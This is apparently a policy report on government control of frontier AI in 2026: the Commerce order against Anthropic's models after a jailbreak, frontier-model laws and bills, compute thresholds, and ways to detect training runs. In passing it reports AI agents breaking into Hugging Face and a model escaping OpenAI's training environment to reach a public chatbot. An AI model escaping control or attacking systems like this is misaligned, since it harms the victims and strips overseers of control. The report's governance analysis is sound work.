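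Commerce's best reply would be that access to a model gives away the technology in practice, because users can distill the model. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese developers doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes do this, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports.

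The comparison isn't perfect, since a competitor may be satisfied with a rough imitation of a model but need a program's exact source code. This difference doesn't help Commerce much, because the imitation is a new model with its own weights, and its existence doesn't prove that anyone released the original model's weights.

The essay suggests Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software. This argument looks weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy.

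Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Given the letter's text, the authority looks plausible when applied to foreign employees who handle weights but doubtful when applied to ordinary users.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion also argued that the model counted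 as "informational materials", which the president's emergency powers do not cover.

Legion had dropped the suit by the end of July, after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)), so no court decided whether using a model is an export. This could easily happen again, because a developer that negotiates may get its model back in under three weeks, much faster than most lawsuits, and its customers then have little left to sue over. HSF Kramer advises companies in this position to consider negotiating first. That is sensible for each company, but it means an order of doubtful legality can work repeatedly without a judge ruling on it.

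Anthropic had other reasons to cooperate. It relied on federal contracts and had recently filed to list its shares, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Fortune (2026) pointed out that an open fight with the administration could have put off investors. So the quick compliance is only weak evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the order was valid.

### Standards, process and favouritism

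On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted and whether Commerce had tested other developers' models against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, ECRA requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology.

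BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler testified at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters.

This was a reasonable defence of is-informed letters in general. But the House members had asked about the process for identifying emerging technologies, which differs from the process for reviewing licences. Lutnick had relied on the emerging-technology power, so Kessler's comparison with licences did not settle whether Lutnick had used that power properly.

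Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm the report. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order, though CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June.

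Critics also suspected favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the military use of its models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was targeting the company. Commerce imposed no similar control on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Officials blamed Anthropic, saying the company had not taken their request seriously enough.

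Lutnick's later comments did little to dispel the suspicion. Asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)). That sounds more like a judgement of the company's behaviour than of a model's risks. It doesn't prove that politics caused the order, since a regulator can have good reasons to distrust a company that won't fix a flaw, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

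In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five senators asked the administration for public criteria, a chance for companies to present technical evidence, and a way to appeal. They also asked what authority officials relied on when they informally requested changes to a model under threat of export controls. The senators cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason the government could not be passive, but they worried that customers who might lose a US model without notice would choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they pointed out that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese developer roughly doubled after the shutdown. One share price is weak evidence of what customers will do, but a hospital or bank that lost a model overnight would have an obvious reason to arrange a substitute.

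### The effect on other developers

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had shown the government the model's abilities beforehand, was limiting the release at the government's request, and had given officials the partners' names. It called the limited release a "short-term step" toward broader availability within weeks.

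This is good evidence that the government can influence a release without a formal order. It is less clear how much the Anthropic letter contributed. OpenAI's executives had just watched a rival lose its best models in an evening, which must have made the request harder to refuse. But the executive order already described early access for chosen partners, and Anthropic itself had limited the first Mythos model to a small group in April, before the letter. OpenAI might have agreed without the letter, though it was not entirely happy with the arrangement. Axios reports that the company had called the government's reviews unsustainable.

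Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. After that, an executive could hardly treat the review as optional, whatever section 3(c) provides.

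Is-informed letters are private, so outsiders can't know whether another developer has received one, but none has become public since June. BIS has not turned the letter's theory into a general rule, and its November rule on remote access does not cover the use of models. Mayer Brown had suggested a more regular option, in which BIS would add models of concern to a temporary category of the control list, ECCN 0Y521, and publish the technical criteria. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence.

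### The four questions for the June order

Unlike a control on chips or data centres, the order applied directly to the developer. It overrode a release decision Anthropic's executives had made three days before. But Anthropic had already trained both models, and the order did not stop it from training another or from letting its American researchers use these two.

Anthropic had few alternatives on the night of 12 June because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer noticed that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. With reliable checks, Anthropic could answer a similar order by cutting off foreign nationals and continuing to serve Americans, which would make the order less damaging to the company and probably easier to resist. A developer could also escape such an order by publishing a model's weights at launch.

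The government acted quickly once it knew about the jailbreak. But it had tested Fable 5 before the launch and still acted only after Amazon's report. If the danger had come from training the model or using it inside the company, acting on 12 June would have been far too late.

An executive who knowingly kept the models online could have faced criminal penalties, but Anthropic complied, so this was never tested. The immediate loss fell on the company, which went 18 days without general sales of its best models. Amodei kept his job and his authority over the next training run. The order's effectiveness also depended on Anthropic being an American company with American servers, contracts and investors. Lutnick could not have switched off a model that a Chinese developer was running on its own chips in China.

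## Requiring permission to train or release a model

Lutnick could make Anthropic withdraw a finished model, but he had no control over whether Anthropic trained it. A law on frontier models could give officials that control. Most of the laws governments had passed by the end of 2026 require much less.

The mildest kind is a duty to disclose. The developer decides what to train and when to release it, but must publish or report certain facts. With a power to block, an official can stop a release or a training run, usually after finding some danger, but the run goes ahead if the official does nothing. Under a licence to train, the developer can't begin until an official agrees, so an official can prevent a run simply by not acting.

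### Laws and promises so far

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose information and gives regulators the power to block models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", though the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

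Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and to tell them to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. But developers don't need the Commission's permission to start training. The duties mainly concern models offered on the European market, so they do little to restrict a model that a company uses only for its own research. The trade publication Forkast reports that the Commission has used its Article 91 power to demand information from more than 30 AI companies. This is active supervision, but it is a much weaker measure than ordering a company to withdraw a model.

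California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a disclosure law. Since January 2026 it has applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the strictest requirements for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The EU's rules could miss those models because they are based on placing a model on the market.

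California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and California could at most require an explanation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups it with the California and New York laws as state rules that her federal bill would take over (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). California may go beyond disclosure. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on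 independent oversight of AI companies (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

The federal government has only a promise from the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. It could still matter inside a company, because a worried director could cite an auditor's warning. But if the chief executive ignored that warning, officials could not use the accord to intervene.

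| Rule | Size of run | Largest fine on the company | Penalty for an executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^25 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
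| White House accord | None | None | None |

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s costs about $140 million. California's largest fine for one violation is less than 1% of that. The European fine could be much larger, at €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion. A board might dismiss a chief executive over such a sum, but the law does not require it to.

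### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, which would then require federal permission. Here "superintelligence" means AI with abilities beyond those of humans, which is what the word meant before the administration began using it for all AI.

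According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill's pause would apply to advanced systems, generally defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased.

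The pause has no fixed end date. A president who disliked the law could delay appointing officials, but this would only prolong the pause. Taken literally, the ban on modifying covered systems would also stop a developer from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw.

After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop qualifying models and separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also inspect models before release and order a developer to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

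The permanent ban covers systems based on what they can do, and the definition of those systems has changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their statement on introducing the bill, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed human performance across most domains. Both versions also covered systems able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

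Some existing models might fall under the ban. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report, says the bill also forbids systems with precursor abilities, such as evading shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), treats similar abilities as part of the definition of superintelligence. On either reading, the bill would have made OpenAI accountable for the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The sponsors expect the department to supervise developers as they remove such abilities, so a developer might be able to keep a model after removing them.

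The penalties depend on a person's role:

- Certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, as could individuals who don't work for a company.
- Employees who are not decision-makers could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry.
- A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, and the government could dissolve it.

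Recklessness in US criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose the pause is in force and the head of research tells the chief executive that a planned run will take 2 × 10^25 operations. If the chief executive approves it, that is almost certainly reckless. If the engineers had honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 and the run overshot because the chips worked better than expected, a prosecutor would have a much weaker case.

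The ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce before training, because nobody can be sure what a run will produce. A prosecutor would have to prove that the executive knew of a serious risk of creating a banned system. An executive who had promised investors such a system would struggle to deny knowing of the risk, but one who had promised only a better coding assistant could argue that the definition was too vague to support a prison sentence. An executive can apply the threshold before ordering a run, though it is a cruder test than the definition.

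Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. Opponents argue that a US pause would let China catch up. Sanders replied that the two countries could negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. The bill makes international agreements a goal of US policy but can't make other countries sign one. The opponents' objection is strongest during the pause, when American developers would have stopped and Chinese developers might not have.

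Neither version had left committee by mid-November. The Associated Press judged that the bill faced long odds, but that was before Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, then called for a pause to be the party's top priority on the first day of the new Congress. The existing bills lapse on 3 January 2027, so members would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto a new version, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. His June executive order would not block a new law, because Congress can override an executive order by statute.

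Crowell & Moring reports that another Democrat, Representative Ro Khanna, plans a bill that would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. The bill would also ban models capable of recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing better AI systems) until federal safeguards are in place.

### Bills that would let officials block a model

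Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It was so broad that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider it. The two representatives split it up, and on 23 July they introduced its rules on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The duties in the FRONTIER Act increase with the developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to Commerce. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that an outside body would certify whether a large developer had followed its chosen safety framework. For a very large developer, a licensed auditor would judge whether the safety practices were good enough. The second audit is much more demanding, because a company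 can follow a bad framework perfectly.

These are disclosure and auditing duties, but section 8 adds a power to block. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore stop a training run or bar a company's own researchers from using a model, whereas the June letter to Anthropic barred only foreign staff from doing so.

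A provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final one would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable, according to PolicyRisk, an unofficial summary of the bill. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, so a company that defied one for 90 days could owe $900 million. A person who wilfully broke an order could face a fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, but nobody would face prison for approving a dangerous run before the order was issued.

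*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the bill would let Commerce see a lot but act only on large events. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was harmed, so Commerce would probably have received a report on the escape from OpenAI's training environment on 20 September. The model reached a public chatbot, which was alarming but would be hard to call an imminent catastrophe. Commerce would also need staff able to judge such a report quickly, and another LessWrong essay argues that *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

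The bill had 11 bipartisan cosponsors by mid-November, when Crowell & Moring reviewed it. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a floor vote in December. The bill's biggest political problem is probably preemption, which means replacing state rules with federal ones. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Preemption is one of the bill's attractions for developers, who would have a single federal standard instead of several state ones.

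Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that the company shared with members of Congress. Covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

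Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but neither it nor any other agency could suspend the model on its own. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

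Under this test, Commerce would probably have lost the argument over Fable 5 if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was right. Officials might have had evidence of a greater danger, and the best argument for involving a court is that a judge would have asked to see it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making it harder to repeat the order that took its best models offline.

Baker Botts points out that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Commerce could still meet the test, because it concerns future harm, but would have no past case to compare with. Getting an order could also take too long. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but Commerce would first have to prepare evidence on a technical question that its own experts might still be debating.

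If the judge did halt a model, the executives would have a personal reason to obey, because a federal injunction binds a company's officers and someone who knowingly defies it risks punishment for contempt of court.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Homeland Security Department a similar emergency power. Lieu's office writes in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that the power covers systems that "could cause catastrophic harm". But Crowell & Moring describe it as applying when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which might be too late.

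### How to count the operations

A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the chips used and the running time, or with the formula *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of training tokens. The two methods should roughly agree for a plain training run. They can differ a lot for reinforcement learning, because the model may generate many answers and learn from only a few of them.

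With *N* weights, writing one token takes about 2*N* operations and learning from it takes about 6*N*. Suppose the model writes eight answers of equal length and the developer trains it only on the best. Each token that it learns from has then taken

$$8 \times 2N + 6N = 22N$$

operations, almost four times what the simple formula gives. A count based on the hardware includes the seven discarded answers. A developer near the threshold would prefer a rule that leaves them out.

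*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. A model that starts with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 1.5 × 10^25 in each yearly update would reach 1.1 × 10^26 with the second update, and so become a frontier model two years after its original run.

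Adding up the compute from every stage can put one company over the limit because of another's work. If a start-up fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the rule, read literally, puts the start-up's version above the limit, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations.

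### Why a fixed number ages

A model can perform better without more training if it spends longer on each answer. Developers have found that models often solve harder problems when they write out more reasoning first. This uses inference compute, which training thresholds don't count, so a model under the threshold may perform like a larger one if its owner pays for more chips to run it.

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, creates another gap. Training a model with 30 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of those answers takes about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the European threshold, yet the model may acquire much of the larger one's skill at a particular task. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated amendments, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the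 computing cost more than $5 million.

More efficient algorithms have the broadest effect, because they let a developer reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

operations after *t* years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which makes *g* a little under 3. The uncertainty was large, with a range of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Sixfold growth is slightly faster than the top of that range.

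| When the developer trains the model | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.0 × 10^26 | 293 days |
| In two years, if efficiency triples yearly | 1.1 × 10^25 | 33 days |
| In two years, if it grows sixfold yearly | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days |

If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the compute needed to train the model would fall below even the 10^25 threshold after about 15 months. If efficiency only tripled each year, that would take 25 months. After two years of sixfold annual growth, a Chinese developer could train such a model in about 107 days with only the 757 rented H100s that the November rule allows without a licence. Efficiency gains therefore weaken BIS's limit on rented compute, just as they weaken a threshold on training compute.

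A regulator could lower the threshold each year, as the Sanders bill allows. To keep covering the same level of ability, the department would have to cut it from 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years of threefold growth a year, or to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years of sixfold growth a year. A university with 100 H100s could reach the lower figure in 81 days. The department would then have to license hundreds of ordinary research projects or accept that the law no longer covered some models it was meant to cover.

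At the same time, a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more and faster chips. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. A threshold can therefore become too low to single out the few leading developers and too high to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. Raising it would narrow coverage to the leading developers but miss more of the dangerous models.

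### The argument over thresholds

The best reason to base training licences on compute is that a developer knows roughly how many operations a large run will take before it starts, because it has to reserve chips and plan a budget. The developer can't test the model's abilities until the model is trained. Officials need a test they can apply before training, and compute is one of the few available.

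A compute threshold also limits how many people a law affects. A student with one H100 running at 40% utilisation would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations. A law with that threshold can exempt small developers without officials having to judge each project.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, criticised this approach in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing, partly because techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model with little extra compute. Epoch's estimates support her argument. GPT-5 would be above the European threshold but below California's. DeepSeek-V3.2 would be below both, although it scored almost as well as Grok 4, which was above both.

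Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the main reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommended using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer study, and other evidence to decide what safeguards those models need. A poor threshold is tolerable if a company that crosses it only has to run tests and write a report. The Sanders bill relies much more heavily on its threshold, because crossing it during the pause could send someone to prison.

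In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, warning that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold. Signing it makes some sense, because SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so an imperfect threshold does less harm. But his warning still applies to a small model trained on biological data, which neither bill would have covered.

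One alternative is to regulate models by capability. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department designate models that meet capability thresholds, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Such thresholds work well for incident reports and release decisions, because someone can test the finished model. They work much less well for a licence to train, because officials would have to predict the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

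Another option is to regulate large companies regardless of the size of any particular training run. The framework behind Anthropic's draft does this in part. According to Baker Botts, it would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A company that trains more efficiently would still be covered by a spending test unless it also spent less. But a new, well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model before it had spent $1 billion in a year, and a law based only on revenue and spending wouldn't cover it.

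Legislators can also include a process for changing the number. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, starts at 10^26 and lets the Energy Secretary propose another definition, subject to Congress's approval, according to the unofficial site Congress Docket. The Sanders bill leaves the yearly adjustment to the new department, which would be faster. When the number determines who may face prison, there is a good argument for requiring Congress to vote on it, but Congress could easily take two years, and efficiency might grow ninefold or more in that time.

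The most workable test for whether a training run needs a licence would probably combine a compute threshold with a spending test and give a regulator some power to add models that both miss. The executive would then have a clear rule for most runs and face uncertainty only about unusual ones.

### The four questions for permission

The EU, California and New York put the duty on the company. The Sanders bill would also hold certain decision-makers personally responsible, both for starting a forbidden training run and for releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act would hold people personally responsible only if they wilfully broke an emergency order.

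An executive can avoid Europe's power to withdraw a model by not offering it there, but the company would lose its European sales. If the US required a licence to train, the easiest way around it would be a smaller training run that relied on distillation or better algorithms. For a company with its chips in Texas, moving a large run abroad would be slow and expensive. An investor could more easily fund a foreign developer, although HK01 reports that the Sanders bill would also forbid funding superintelligence.

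A licensing authority learns of a training run before it starts if the developer applies. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, Commerce would depend on company reports and outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft allows an evaluator up to 72 hours, which is longer than the agents in July needed to break into Hugging Face and do their damage, judging by the attack's first days.

No executive would pay a fine under the European, California or New York rules for approving a dangerous run. A possible 20-year prison sentence would give executives a stronger reason not to approve one, especially those rich enough to ignore a fine. But a chief executive who risked prison might leave the final approval to a subordinate, and prosecutors would then have to prove who had really decided.

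## Finding out about a training run in time to stop it

Officials with the power to halt a training run can use it only if they hear about the run before it ends. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it reaches 10^26, the threshold in California and New York, in about 29 days. In that month, someone outside the company has to notice the run, work out what it is and tell a person who can act.

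Some signs appear much earlier. The seller knows how many chips it is shipping, often months ahead. The power company would almost certainly notice the demand from a large data centre, since 100,000 H100s at 700 watts each draw up to 70 megawatts, before counting any other equipment. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud contract lists the customer, the number of chips and the rental period. The number of chips and the period set an upper limit on the size of the run. At full utilisation, 100,000 H100s can do 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

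A company's chips, power and contracts look much the same whether it is training a new model or serving users with an old one. Usually only its staff know for certain which it is doing. Anyone with access can test the finished model, but only after training has produced the weights.

| Source of information | What it reveals | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Report by the developer | Runs under way or planned | The developer |
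| Report by a cloud provider | The customer, its chips and the rental period | The provider |
| Chip location check | Roughly where a chip is | The chipmaker and the data centre |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips | The data centre |
| Evaluator inside the company | How a model behaves during training | The developer |
| Whistleblower | What managers know or intend | One employee |

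### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training activities, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

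The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. A person who wilfully refused to report risked up to a year in prison, but an executive who reported a dangerous run could still go ahead with it.

In September 2024 BIS proposed that developers report every quarter, by the 15th of the following month, on covered training runs and on any they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer.

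In January 2024, Commerce had separately proposed requiring US cloud providers to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer that was training a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have revealed a training run by OpenAI on rented chips.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made either proposal final. No federal reporting duty has replaced it.

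### A month-long run and a quarterly deadline

Suppose executives decide on 20 July to start the example run on 1 August, and they stop it on 30 August, when it reaches 10^26 operations. The table shows how several rules would apply to this run, including the two that never took effect.

| Rule | Officials hear by | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to train | Before 1 August | Not started |
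| EU AI Act | 3 August | Two days in |
| 2024 proposal for cloud providers, if the customer is foreign | 16 August | About half done |
| 2024 proposal for quarterly reports | 15 October | Finished 46 days earlier |
| California's SB 53 | The model's release | Finished |

The European date assumes that the developer intends to sell the model in the EU and knows on 20 July that the run will pass 10^25 operations. The cloud provider's date assumes that the provider recognises the run on the first day. California's authorities might learn sooner about a serious incident, which a developer must generally report within 15 days.

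The quarterly proposal would have worked better if the executives had decided on the run in June. The developer would then have listed it among its plans in the 15 July report, 17 days before the run started. Deciding a few weeks later would have delayed the notice by three months. Even 17 days is short notice, because the developer could take the full 30 days to answer BIS's questions and reply in mid-August, halfway through the run.

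A duty to give notice a fixed time before a run, say 60 days, would avoid this dependence on the calendar. Developers already have most of the information before a large run. They could fairly object that they often restart or redesign runs, so they would have to keep amending their notices, and that they would be telling the government about their most valuable plans. These are reasons to make the form short and confidential, but they don't justify accepting a report six weeks after the run.

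### Where the chips are

A location check can help reveal chips that smugglers have moved to an undeclared cluster. One method is a ping, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

$$d = \frac{200 \times t}{2}$$

where *d* is in kilometres and *t* is the time for the round trip in milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai. A slow answer proves much less, because a busy network also causes delay.

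The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a safeguard against diversion for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists options including pings, site audits, and certifications by US companies that control the chips. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

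By early December the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Commerce could then take up to a year to impose the requirement under the March text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Eastland's sources said negotiators had changed little of that text.

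In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

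Fleet Intelligence collects readings from each server and sends them to Nvidia. On newer chips, it also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence estimates location partly from signal delay and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as the single cluster in the example. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers that don't comply.

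Inspectors can count chips and compare the total with sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using such counts to rule out data centres too small for a large training run, so officials can concentrate on the rest. Inspections work better when they are unannounced. Rehman objects that the March text provides only for "periodic" audits, which an operator could prepare for.

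These checks reveal where a chip is but not who is using it, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips sent abroad.

### Telling training from other work

Much of the recent research concerns what the chips are doing. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate and exchange results in step, repeating the cycle about once a second, and the cluster's power use rises and falls with each cycle. A cluster serving users has no such steady rhythm, because new requests keep changing the work.

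Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method for finding this rhythm with a meter that is outside the operator's control and takes only two readings a second. In five-minute recordings, the method found at least 96% of undisguised runs and gave false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large run. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an inspector who trusted each result separately would get about three false alarms on a day without a large run.

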